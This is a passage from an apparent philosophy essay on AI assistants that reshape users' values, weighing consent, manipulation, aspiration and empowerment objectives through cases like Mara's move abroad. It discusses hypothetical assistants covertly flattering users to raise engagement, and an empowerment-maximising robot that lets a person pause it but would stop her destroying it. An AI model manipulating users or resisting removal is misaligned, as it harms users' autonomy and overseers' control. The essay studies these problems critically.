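Defenders of objective lists can also point out that self-direction is on the list. Suppose the assistant arranges Mara's move behind her back, which lowers her self-direction abroad from 8 to 4. The total for moving falls from 27 to 23, below the 24 for staying, so on this view the assistant should not arrange the move. But if her achievement abroad were 10 instead of 8, the secret move would score 25 and the assistant should go ahead. Someone who thinks Mara has a right to decide for herself will not accept that a better career can outweigh that right. To satisfy them, the designer has to treat Mara's authority over the decision as a limit on what the assistant may do, and not only as one of the goods it promotes.

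The strongest reply is that critics of paternalism need such a standard too. Alice's assistant soothed her until she ate badly and felt fine about it. She now thinks she lacks nothing, so anyone who thinks she is badly off must be relying on something other than her present satisfaction. A critic may answer that the fault lies in how the assistant changed her. That would explain a complaint against the assistant, but people can also change for the worse without anyone causing it. Hawkins mentions Phineas Gage, the railway worker who, in the familiar account, became a different man after an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull. Suppose he had been perfectly content afterwards, with no friends and no work he could keep. Most of us would still think the accident had been bad for him, even though nobody had manipulated him.

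## Judging how the change came about

Many people would say that Alice's assistant wronged her by the way it changed her, whatever we think of the life she ended up with. This view extends the rights-based reply to Parfit, which holds that we can wrong people without leaving them worse off. If that is right, a user can be glad of who she has become and still have a complaint about how an assistant changed her.

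### Wronging without harming

The philosopher James Woodward defended the general idea in 1986. Suppose an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved his life, but it still violated his right to equal treatment.

Seana Shiffrin made a similar point about consent in 1999. In her example, a rich man drops gold from a plane as a gift to the people below, and some of it breaks a man's arm. The man keeps the gold and may be better off overall, but the donor injured him without asking and owes him an apology. Shiffrin thought we may injure an unconscious person to save her from something worse, but not just to give her an extra benefit. Rahul Kumar argued in 2003 that wronging someone means failing to treat her as she could legitimately expect, whether or not this leaves her worse off.

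Manipulation seems to be a wrong of this sort. If Mara's assistant tricks her into moving abroad, she may rate her new life at 9, but the assistant still tricked her. However, the man with the gold is the same self before and after his injury, whereas Mara's new values may make her a different self. If they do, the self who never agreed to the trick no longer exists, and her new self has no wish to complain.

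This doesn't remove the wrong. If the Mara who lives abroad is the same self that the assistant tricked, she can forgive the trick, but forgiving it implies that it was wrong. If she is a different self, she has no standing to excuse a wrong done to someone else. Either way, the assistant wronged somebody who existed when it acted. Parfit's case of the fourteen-year-old mother is harder because there was nobody for her to wrong before she conceived her child.

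Consent causes more trouble when the earlier self agrees to a change and the later self objects. Suppose Derek asks his assistant to make him a poet, and the poet he becomes hates his life. The poet can point out that nobody asked him, but the self who results from a change can never give permission in advance. Requiring that permission would rule out every change of values, even those people make to themselves. A view based on consent therefore has to let the earlier self decide, which leaves the unhappy poet very little basis for complaint.

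### The right to find out for oneself

Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, gives this authority to the person who faces the choice. He imagines Jill, who has a scholarship to a distant university, and her childhood sweetheart Jack, who wants to spend his life in their village and is thinking of trying to stop her. Jack can't decide whether to stop her by asking what would be best for her, because university may be a transformative experience for her, and Akhlaghi thinks it would be arbitrary to favour either her present or her future interests.

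He concludes that Jill has a right to decide for herself whether to discover, by making the choice, how her life will go and who she will become. He calls this the right to revelatory autonomy. It rests on the value of helping to shape who one becomes, so it is stronger for the choice to go to university than for the choice to eat a first cheeseburger. Her future self will have the same right over later choices, but not over this one. Other people have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs the right, as would be the case if she wanted to find out what a killing spree was like.

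Akhlaghi counts even rational persuasion as interference. A good argument can crowd out someone's own deliberation if it comes too early or too forcefully. An argument is also disrespectful if the speaker claims to know what the experience would be like for the listener, as an assistant would by assuring Mara that she will love it abroad. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, he accepts some requested advice, such as factual information.

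Akhlaghi wrote about preventing transformative choices, whereas Mara's assistant may encourage one. *Don't Tell Me to Change* (Silver, 2026) defends a right *not* to have transformative experiences, also because self-authorship matters. By declining to change, a person can affirm the choices that made her who she is. An assistant that respected both rights would neither talk Mara out of leaving nor pressure her to go.

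*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) rejects Akhlaghi's account, arguing that it does no better than its rivals in what it requires us to know. One of Akhlaghi's examples suggests why. He thinks we may stop a friend from cutting off the lower half of their body to learn what that is like, because the harm would be gratuitous. But we can't judge the harm gratuitous without already having some idea of how the experience would turn out.

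A right over choices also does little to prevent dependence, because Mara may drift into it one evening at a time without ever facing a transformative choice.

### Help with aspiration

Some users want to change and need help. Agnes Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* is about people who try to acquire values they do not yet hold. Someone who takes up classical music because she suspects it has value cannot yet give a music lover's reasons for listening. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which she partly grasps now and will fully grasp only if she succeeds. Lang (2025) explains in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that Callard thinks such a person needs mentors and encouragement, but that no mentor can do the work for her.

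An assistant could suggest a first concert, explain what to listen for and, when she gets bored, remind her why she started. It could disagree when she says she has no ear for music. But if it made her love music by bypassing her own efforts, she would have the value without having aspired to it. Aspiration also connects the two selves more closely than Parfit's argument allows, because the present self is trying to become the resulting one.

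In her 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann extends this idea to AI. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how a change comes about, not by whether the new values are good.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something in the music and listens attentively for weeks until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley watches jazz videos because a recommender system keeps offering them. Daniel's change is legitimate because he directed it and could have slowed it, stopped it or turned to something else. Elsa largely lost that ability. Finley's case is unclear because nobody coerced Finley, but the recommender directed the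 change and may have made it harder to stop.

Her standard also explains how an assistant can do wrong by holding someone back. If it suggests hobbies only from the interests Daniel has already recorded, he may never come across jazz. But some worthwhile changes, such as becoming a parent, cannot be stopped halfway. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes rule out good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless everyone could back out.

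### When influence is manipulation

Elsa's cult clearly manipulates her, but an assistant's influence may be harder to classify. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, identify four features that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- *Incentives*: changing the user would raise the reward the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. This does not require a humanlike mind.
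- *Covertness*: the user is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves her worse off.

They do not turn the list into a single definition, because each feature causes problems. A system may have an incentive but never act on it. Intent is hard to establish in a language model because researchers cannot directly read its picture of the world. People also disagree about which changes are harmful. A view that judges the process should not require harm, because otherwise a manipulated user who was glad afterwards would have no complaint.

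Covertness seems the most promising feature. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that an attempt to influence someone who knows about it is persuasion if she meaningfully assents and coercion if she does not. Suppose Mara sees through her assistant's flattery, wishes it would stop, and finds that it works on her anyway. The assistant coerces her by this test. Yet they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and flattery leaves all her options open.

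*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from her. That definition covers an assistant that secretly aims to get Mara to renew her subscription, but not one that openly aims to get her to emigrate and hides only its methods. Manipulation also doesn't require lies, since someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you truthfully about recent crashes.

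### The anchoring problem

Suppose an assistant avoids manipulation and tries to help its user become who she hopes to be. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of her, one of who she is and one of who she aspires to be, and gives advice that should bring the first closer to the second. Her aspirations may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and they will change. The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, which risks locking her into them. Or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever values or aspirations she has at the moment, which indulges every lapse and whim. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these the anchoring problem.

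Suppose the user has told the adviser that she wants to be a vegetarian, and a generous host offers her meat. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that she doesn't see herself that way. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be talking herself out of it because dinner smells good. Lang thinks the first two are fairly easy to tell apart if she is honest and knows herself, since she will say either that she never held the value or that she no longer does. But she could also say either of these if she were making excuses.

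Lang borrows Callard's account of weakness of will, in which a person has a dominant outlook that she endorses on reflection and a subordinate one that sometimes moves her to act. He thinks the adviser should support the dominant outlook by default, but not always, because the subordinate one may be the beginning of a new aspiration. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong, and an adviser that always supported his dominant outlook would have told him to turn Jim in.

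Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks the user what she used to believe, what she felt when it made its suggestion and why the old value no longer seems right. It expects her to keep her values unless something has changed. If she says something has, she must give it reason to believe her, but she need not prove that the new value is better. A sudden, large and poorly explained change requires more support than a small one. The adviser must also explain its own doubts, but it cannot veto her decision. If the evidence remains unclear, it waits before revising its models.

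Co-reasoning gives the user more say than anchoring does and pushes back more than chasing does, but it asks a lot of both the user and the adviser. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people judged which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average they changed their answers to repeated cases around 6–20% of the time, and more often when the cases were difficult. An adviser that asked for reasons after every inconsistency would often be asking about noise. Co-reasoning also favours people who can explain themselves. Huck could not have justified his change of heart, and Lang leaves the problem of users with little self-insight to future work.

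The adviser may also create the values it claims to find. If it tells a trusting user that she is ambitious, she may believe it and become ambitious. Lang calls this the interference problem, and thinks the risk is greatest for isolated, impressionable people who consult the adviser constantly. He would let users choose how strongly it may influence them, and otherwise have it stick to plainly worded facts. He adds that advertisers, friends and families already influence us. They do, but unlike the adviser, they do not usually keep a model of who we want to be and decide when to revise it.

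### Limits on how far preferences may move

Kanwal and Tran also propose restricting influence by rule. Their AI system would pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid setting her immediate wants, goals and deeper values against each other. She should endorse, in retrospect, how events unfolded. The system should not change her too much or too fast, or make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should preserve her options.

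The limit on total change is the easiest to state. If $\theta_t$ stands for her preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the system's policy and $\pi_0$ for a policy chosen for comparison, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between her expected preferences under each policy, and $B$ is the amount of influence allowed. A second limit applies to the distance at each step.

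Mara's table shows that the choice of $d$ can decide which change is forbidden. If we treat each self's ratings of the three lives as its preferences and look at a single period after the change, the self who moves differs from the self who stays by 4, 6 and 1 points, and the self who relies on the assistant differs from her by 2, 0 and 8. Adding the differences gives 11 for moving and 10 for relying, so a limit of 10 would forbid the move and permit the dependence. Straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, gives about 7.3 for moving and 8.2 for relying, so a limit of 8 would permit the move and forbid the dependence. Kanwal and Tran mention both measures as possibilities. Neither measure depends on whether Mara chose the change or the assistant tricked her into it.

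The other constraints have difficulties too. Someone who aspires to new values may experience inner conflict for years, so a strict limit on it could stop an assistant from helping her. The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, since an assistant can meet it by changing the user. The constraint on factual beliefs would prevent some of this, but a person can change her values without believing anything false. Kanwal and Tran do not claim that their five constraints are uniquely correct, and say that deciding which changes count as improvements takes further value judgements.

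### Three ways for Mara to move

Suppose Mara moves abroad in three versions of her story and rates her life there at 9 each time. If we judge only by the result, we must treat all three versions alike.

In the first version, she asks what moving would involve, and the assistant tells her about jobs, rents and how earlier emigrants have fared, including those who came home. She learns that she had overestimated how hard moving would be and decides to go. (This version drops the table's assumption that her original rating of 5 contained no mistakes.) The change is legitimate if the assistant chose the evidence fairly. If it had mentioned only the happy emigrants, the advice could have been manipulative even if every statement was true.

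Even fair evidence has limits. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) argues that AI cannot make a transformative choice rational, if a rational choice is one that maximises expected value. An assistant could predict how Mara will value life abroad from the experience of similar people, but the prediction would reflect their values, not hers. It could study her messages and past choices, but these don't show how she would value a life she hasn't led. A simulation of her future self would not be the woman she might become. Even perfect predictions would not settle how much weight her future preferences deserve against her present ones, because that is a question about values.

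Villiger is more optimistic about what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, where neither option is better but they are not equally good either. Someone choosing between medicine and philosophy can commit herself to medicine by making a reason for it her own, such as wanting to be responsible for other people's well-being. A conversation with an assistant can prompt her to find such a reason, or she can adopt one from what it writes. Villiger thinks the reason is hers if she recognises and endorses it. If she merely does what the assistant recommends, she has not committed herself to anything.

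In the second version, the assistant tells Mara every evening that she is too gifted for her town. She takes this for an honest opinion and moves abroad. Suppose the assistant's training rewarded long conversations, and lonely newcomers talk more. The assistant then has an incentive to get her to leave, and it influences her covertly, so it has wronged her even though she loves her new life. That doesn't mean anyone should try to restore her old values. She is entitled to the truth about what the assistant did, and she can decide for herself whether to stay.

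In the third version, Mara says she wants to become bolder and asks the assistant to push her. It encourages her to speak up at work, then to travel alone, and finally to apply for a job abroad. She knows what it is doing and can tell it to stop. Carroll, Chan and colleagues allow for this kind of consent. Their example is someone who asks a recommender system to influence her to learn more mathematics. This version can be as legitimate as the first, though the assistant pushes her much harder.

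But Mara asked to be bolder, not to emigrate. She might have meant only that she wanted to argue with her boss. If the assistant treats emigration as the natural next step, it has decided for her what being bolder involves, so it should ask whether this is what she had in mind. She might also permit it to flatter her, as a runner might let a coach lie about how many laps are left. But the runner learns the truth at the finish and can judge the coach by the same standards as before, while Mara may learn it only after her standards have changed.

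### Influence over the verdict

These verdicts depend on what Mara asked for, what she understood and whether she could have stopped. An assistant that has talked to her for years can affect all three. It might have spent months praising adventurous people before she asked for help becoming bolder. Her request would be sincere, and a record of that conversation alone would look like consent.

The assistant can also change Mara's view of what counts as acceptable influence. After a year of flattery, she may say that this is simply how friends talk, and approve of everything the assistant did. Lang considers letting each user choose the theory of value change that the adviser uses to judge revisions to their values, but finds this self-defeating. If the adviser approved a change to that theory, it would give up the authority on which it had approved the change. Designers therefore have to set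 some fixed standards themselves. But Mara may come to reject those standards for good reasons, and the assistant would then have to use the same standards to judge her rejection.

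## Keeping the user's options open

If designers cannot find standards that Mara will never have good reason to reject, they could have the assistant make sure that whoever she becomes can choose for herself, instead of trying to decide which of her selves is right. If Mara moves abroad and regrets it, she can act on her regret as long as she still has savings, friends at home and the habit of making her own decisions. Having these is little burden to her if she is happy with the move.

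In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues compare such an assistant to a good parent, who equips a child to make important decisions instead of settling in advance which life would be best. The assistant doesn't have to know what its user wants. Soothing Alice or making her easier to please would not raise its score, because neither increases the number of things she can do.

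### Counting futures in bits

*Empowerment* is a measure of how many different outcomes a person can bring about by her own actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of it as "how much control or influence" an agent has. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, write the empowerment of a person in situation $s$ as

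$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} I(A; S_T \mid s) = \max_{p(A \mid s)} \big[ H(S_T \mid s) - H(S_T \mid A, s) \big]$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions over $T$ steps, $S_T$ is the situation at the end, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information $I$, which measures how much better we could predict where she ends up if we knew what she did. The maximum is taken over every possible way of choosing the actions, regardless of what she would actually do. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because the same formula gives the amount of information a telephone line can carry. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, measures the outcome by what the agent's own sensors later register, so an effect she can never perceive adds nothing.

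When her actions fully determine the outcome, the second entropy is zero. The first is largest when she is equally likely to end up in each of the $n$ states she can reach, where it equals $\log_2 n$. In this case, empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states, and each doubling of that number adds one bit. Chance can reduce empowerment to zero, as when someone has two buttons that both trigger the same coin toss. She has two actions and two possible outcomes, but 0 bits of empowerment.

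Suppose an observer counts the distinct futures that Mara could bring about over the next few years from each of her three lives.

| | Stay | Move | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures within reach | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Empowerment in bits | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Present self's rating | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The assistant should encourage Mara to move, even though her present self would rather stay. It should not draw her into relying on it, even if she would then rate her life a 10. These conclusions don't require deciding which life is better for her. But the number of futures counted as within her reach depends on how far ahead the observer looks. If Mara could easily emigrate in three years, a longer view would also count the futures abroad as reachable from home, and staying might score as high as moving.

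### Assistants that clear the way

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person. An assistant could move the blocks but didn't know where she wanted to go. When it tried to infer her goal and treated every square as a candidate, she reached it in 50% of trials. The assistant sometimes pushed a block onto her goal, and she then stood beside it, giving no further clue. When the assistant maximised her empowerment instead, she always reached her goal. When the assistant had only two candidates and one was right, inferring her goal was just as reliable and took about half as many steps as maximising empowerment.

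They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so they trained the copilot with a bonus for keeping the craft where random manoeuvres would lead to widely varying positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept many positions within reach and prevented a landing.

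Myers and colleagues made the method practical in more complex settings by replacing channel capacity with *effective empowerment*, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about later states, given how she actually behaves. An assistant can estimate this by watching her. The researchers tested the method in a cooperative cooking game with a simulated cook. In the most cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant scored 91 on average, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward function.

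Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) then turned to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained assistants that suggest code as someone types. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result while typing predictable code, so the assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where a real decision begins. To train the assistant, they cut a finished program at a random point and used a language model to estimate how likely the text after the cut was. They kept the longest stretch whose probability stayed above a threshold, and the assistant learned to suggest only that stretch.

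In a double-blind study, 18 people programmed with this assistant and with an ordinary model whose suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (word fragments). Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using this assistant more. They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, against 6.18% of the ordinary model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. In tests with a simulated programmer, the method raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over assistants the researchers had trained to continue the code for a set length.

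Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to agents that take predictable actions on a user's behalf. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, also proposes empowerment as a training signal. But a predictable action can still matter. Mara rings her mother every Sunday, and an assistant could guess most of what she will say, but the call matters because Mara makes it herself. After some years of relying on the assistant, nearly everything she does might be predictable, and the method would then hand nearly all of it to the assistant.

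### Power to reach goals

The original measure counts outcomes without asking whether anyone might want them. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose counting goals instead. In the newer version of their measure, which Heitzig and Potham (2026) set out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a person's power is

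$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(s, g)^{\zeta}$$

The sum runs over all the goals $g$ that she might conceivably have, and every goal counts equally. $C_h(s,g)$ is the probability that she would reach $g$ if she tried, reduced a little for delay. If she can choose among $k$ goals and reach any of them for certain, her power is $\log_2 k$ bits. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. At the suggested value of 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives her 1 bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives her 0 bits, since $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$ and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

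In a small simulation, a robot maximising this kind of measure shared a grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, though nobody had told it where she wanted to go.

Because the measure models how the person would actually pursue each goal, including her mistakes, the robot would limit how many options it offers her. If $\beta$ stands for how reliably she picks the option that suits her goal, the best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, which is 19 when $\beta$ is 3 and $\zeta$ is 2. The robot would also ask her to confirm before it does something irreversible. If she gives the wrong order 10% of the time, asking once raises her chance of getting what she wants from 0.89 to 0.96, after a small discount for delay, and asking twice doesn't raise it further.

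Heitzig and Potham's robot would usually let a person pause it but prevent her from destroying it, because a pause would only interrupt its help, while destroying it would end that help for good. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this one doesn't treat her decision as evidence about what she wants. If Mara's assistant worked this way, then the more useful it became to her, the more reason it would have to stop her from getting rid of it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce a user's dependence on such a system by making it assume a small probability that it will one day start acting at random or even acting to reduce her power.

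### Useless options and real commitments

More options are not always worth having. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and a robot that, for three steps, can either let her reach any of them or block them all and give her a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals. With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows $8 \times 8 \times 8 = 512$ different histories, or 9 bits. If the robot lets her pursue her goals, she can reach one of the four at any of the three steps, or none, which allows 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. Because the board allows more histories, a robot that maximises her empowerment gives her the switches and blocks her goals.

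Mara's assistant could do much the same. Suppose it offers her sixteen kinds of conversation every evening and the observer counts each as a separate future. Reliance then scores 4 bits, while moving scores 3. Heitzig and Potham's measure would avoid this if nobody had listed the sixteen conversations among her possible goals, but the result would then depend on who writes the list.

People also give up options on purpose. Suppose that after moving, Mara falls in love and wants to marry someone whose work ties them both to one city. Marriage would leave her four futures instead of eight, so an assistant maximising her empowerment would have a reason to talk her out of it. Myers and colleagues raise the case of a family that decides to have a child and can no longer travel as it likes. They don't want assistants to discourage people from having children, and they describe such conflicts as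 perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Such an assistant would also have had a reason to dissuade the young Russian from signing away his estates, because he signed the document to deprive his later self of a choice.

The measure already credits Mara with being able to marry, so marrying adds nothing. A defender can say that marriage opens up futures too, such as growing old with someone who has known you for decades, but Mara could already reach those while she was free to marry, along with all the ones she gives up. Heitzig and Potham have a better reply. If the assistant always stopped her, marriage would no longer be a goal she could reach, so an assistant that counts it among her goals must eventually let her go ahead. In their model the robot asks for confirmation and then obeys. That removes the absurd result of an assistant that never lets its user commit to anything, though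 the assistant still has a reason to delay the wedding, because delay keeps her other futures open longer.

### A change of values with no loss of options

Marriage changes what Mara can do, but an assistant can also change what she wants without changing what she can do. After Bob's recommender has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he can still read the same newspapers and see the same friends. His empowerment hasn't changed, because the formula counts everything he could do, including things he would no longer choose to do. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has no incentive either to convert Bob or to avoid converting him, so it might do so as a side effect of something else.

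Measures based on how people really behave can detect such changes, but they may give higher scores to the wrong ones. Effective empowerment is low when someone's actions are easy to predict, and people with firm convictions are often easy to predict. Suppose Mara has eight futures within reach, chooses one of them 93% of the time and chooses each of the others 1% of the time. Her choice then carries only about 0.56 bits of information about the outcome. If she had no convictions and picked at random, it would carry 3 bits. An assistant able to influence her character could raise its score by making her fickle. The reason, according to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, is that the input that achieves channel capacity is random, whereas someone rationally pursuing a goal tends to avoid randomness.

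Heitzig and Potham's measure rewards effectiveness instead. In their 2025 model, a person's rationality can vary with her circumstances, so the robot has an incentive to make her more rational by changing those circumstances, perhaps by teaching her something. But suppose Mara's loyalty to her parents would make her bungle any attempt to settle abroad. If the assistant weakened that loyalty, she could reach more of the goals on the list, and her measured power would rise. The assistant would have a reason to turn her into someone with wider powers even if she now regards her loyalty as the best thing about her.

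Kanwal and Tran conclude that nobody can judge empowerment by external states alone, since an assistant also shapes what a person believes and prefers. They want the assistant to keep open the ways a person's values could still develop, which would count against narrowing Bob's outlook. But becoming a conspiracy theorist is also one way a person's values can develop, so a designer who wanted to keep the good possibilities open would need to say which ones are good.

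### Other people's options

So far we have considered only Mara's options, but an assistant that increases one person's options may reduce someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one. They studied the effect in 400 randomly generated grids, each with a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less influence over her future than she would have had with an assistant acting at random.

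| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The percentages are the shares of grids in which the bystander lost influence. Maximising empowerment disempowered her in fewer grids than inferring a goal did, and in far fewer once the assistant had more abilities. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing a particular goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop them. The empowerment calculation already included random movement by the bystander, so the assistant had less reason to freeze her. An assistant maximising empowerment still disempowered her in at least a quarter of the grids, sometimes just by leaving her trapped in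 a corner that the user never needed to visit.

In a further test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. This helped the bystander in 52% of the layouts where she had previously lost influence and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

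Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone and gives extra protection to people with little power. At the setting they chose in 2025, nothing the robot could do for one person who already has two options would make up for reducing another person's options from two to one. The formula is less decisive in ordinary conflicts. Suppose Mara can move only if her sister stays to look after their parents, so that Mara goes from four futures to eight and her sister from eight to four. The two arrangements get the same score, regardless of which sister wants to leave.

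### Whose goals go into the count

Most of these objections would lose their force if the measure gave more weight to options that people care about. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle way between an assistant that ignores its user's goals and one that serves them directly. The assistant would assign a probability to each goal its user might have, update these probabilities as it learned about her, and weight the goals accordingly.

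In Mara's case, the weights determine the result. Suppose she could reach fourteen different futures in all from home, from abroad and under reliance, and that she is certain to reach any future open to her if she tries. Each number below is the share of the total weight that falls on futures open to her.

| Whose goals set the weights | Stay | Move | Rely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's: all fourteen count equally | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
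| Present self | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The self that each course produces | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

If the weights are equal, the assistant encourages the move. If they reflect her present goals, it leaves her at home, as an assistant that deferred to her would. If they change as her goals change, it draws her into relying on it, because she would then want little beyond the two futures she could still reach. The designer again has to choose between her present self and the resulting self.

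Equal weights avoid that choice, but someone still has to decide what counts as one future. If the observer grouped the futures abroad by country instead of by city, there might be three instead of eight, and staying would score higher. The proof by Myers and colleagues that effective empowerment helps people get what they want likewise assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that no data about the particular user is needed. They also warn that a system might end up with a "convenient" set of goals that makes its own work look better than it is.

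These choices matter less if empowerment is a limit rather than a target. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could pursue some other objective as long as people's power never falls below its starting level. If that level is the four futures Mara has at home, the assistant may not draw her into dependence but may help her either stay or move. She makes the choice herself, and the observer's count only has to be roughly right. But if having a child would leave her with three futures, the assistant also couldn't help her become a parent. A designer could make an exception for options she gives up voluntarily. Mara might then give up her other futures to rely on the assistant, and the designer would have to judge whether she had chosen this freely or the assistant had led her to it.

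## Is a changed user a different self?

The parallel between Mara and the people in Depletion may fail because she is the same human being whether she stays at home, moves abroad or comes to rely on the assistant. She can therefore compare her life with the one she would otherwise have led. If her actual life is worse, the assistant has harmed her in the ordinary way, as a doctor harms a patient by prescribing the wrong drug. On this objection, the harm has a victim, so we don't need the principles that philosophers devised for people who would otherwise never have existed.

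### One human being throughout

Defenders of the parallel can reply that "the same person" has several meanings. *Numerical identity* means being one and the same thing, rather than two things that are exactly alike. DRZE's *Numerical identity*, a page from a German reference centre for bioethics, explains that this kind of identity has no degrees. *Practical identity* consists of the values, goals and ways of living that guide a person's choices, and these can change a little or a lot.

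In *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, Hummel (2018) names the two most popular theories of numerical identity over time. Animalism holds that each of us is a human animal and remains the same person as long as that animal persists. The rival theory holds that psychological continuity makes us the same person over time. Animalism counts Mara as one person on every course.

The psychological theory probably does too, because of a distinction Parfit drew. Two selves are psychologically *connected* to the extent that memories, beliefs, values and intentions carry over directly from one to the other. They are psychologically *continuous* if a chain of strong connections links them, even when they have little in common. Suppose Mara keeps 90% of her values from each year to the next. After twenty years she has only about 12% of the values she started with, but each year's self is strongly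 connected to the next, so she is still the same person. Only a sudden, sweeping change would break the chain, such as the erasure of memories and values that the scientist offers Chloe.

Parfit thought that connectedness matters more than continuity. Urminsky and Bartels, in *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, explain his view that the less of a person's character, beliefs and ambitions will survive in a future self, the less reason she has to care about that self. They also describe an experiment in which some students about to graduate read that graduation would greatly change their identity, while others read that their identity would stay much the same. The students then entered real lotteries, choosing between a $120 gift certificate in a week and one worth up to $240 in a year. Those who expected a greater change chose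 the early prize more often. People's concern for their future selves seems to depend on how connected they feel to them, though the experiment can't show whether people ought to care less about a future self who feels less connected.

Parfit's view only partly answers the objection, because connectedness comes in degrees. A person in Depletion either would or would not have existed under Conservation. But if the Mara who relies on her assistant shares a third of her values and attachments with the woman she would have been at home, the life at home would have been partly hers. Her complaint might be weaker if the connection is weak, but it would disappear only if there were no connection at all.

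### Becoming a different person

Others make stronger claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought big decisions turn us into a "different person" because they change our core beliefs and desires. Paul adds that we can't take up a distant future self's point of view from the inside. Some philosophers call this a replacement model, because someone else seems to replace the person who made the choice.

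If a changed user is literally a new person, the assistant's conduct looks worse, because relying on it ends the existence of the present Mara, who never wanted that. Choosing Depletion doesn't end anyone's existence.

Rebecca Chan (2019) thinks that a transformed person can be metaphysically the same but have a different practical identity, and that self-interest extends only to a future self who shares one's practical identity. Her example is Pascal's Wager, which recommends trying to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. According to Chan, the reward would not benefit the non-believer, since faith would give her a different practical identity. By the same reasoning, the 10 that Mara would give to a life of relying on the assistant is no benefit to her now, so the assistant can't claim to be doing her a favour. But this reasoning also implies that later misery would not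 be bad for her now, which is hard to accept. Someone who expects to lose all her ideals by the age of sixty still has a reason to want an anaesthetic for an operation at sixty-one.

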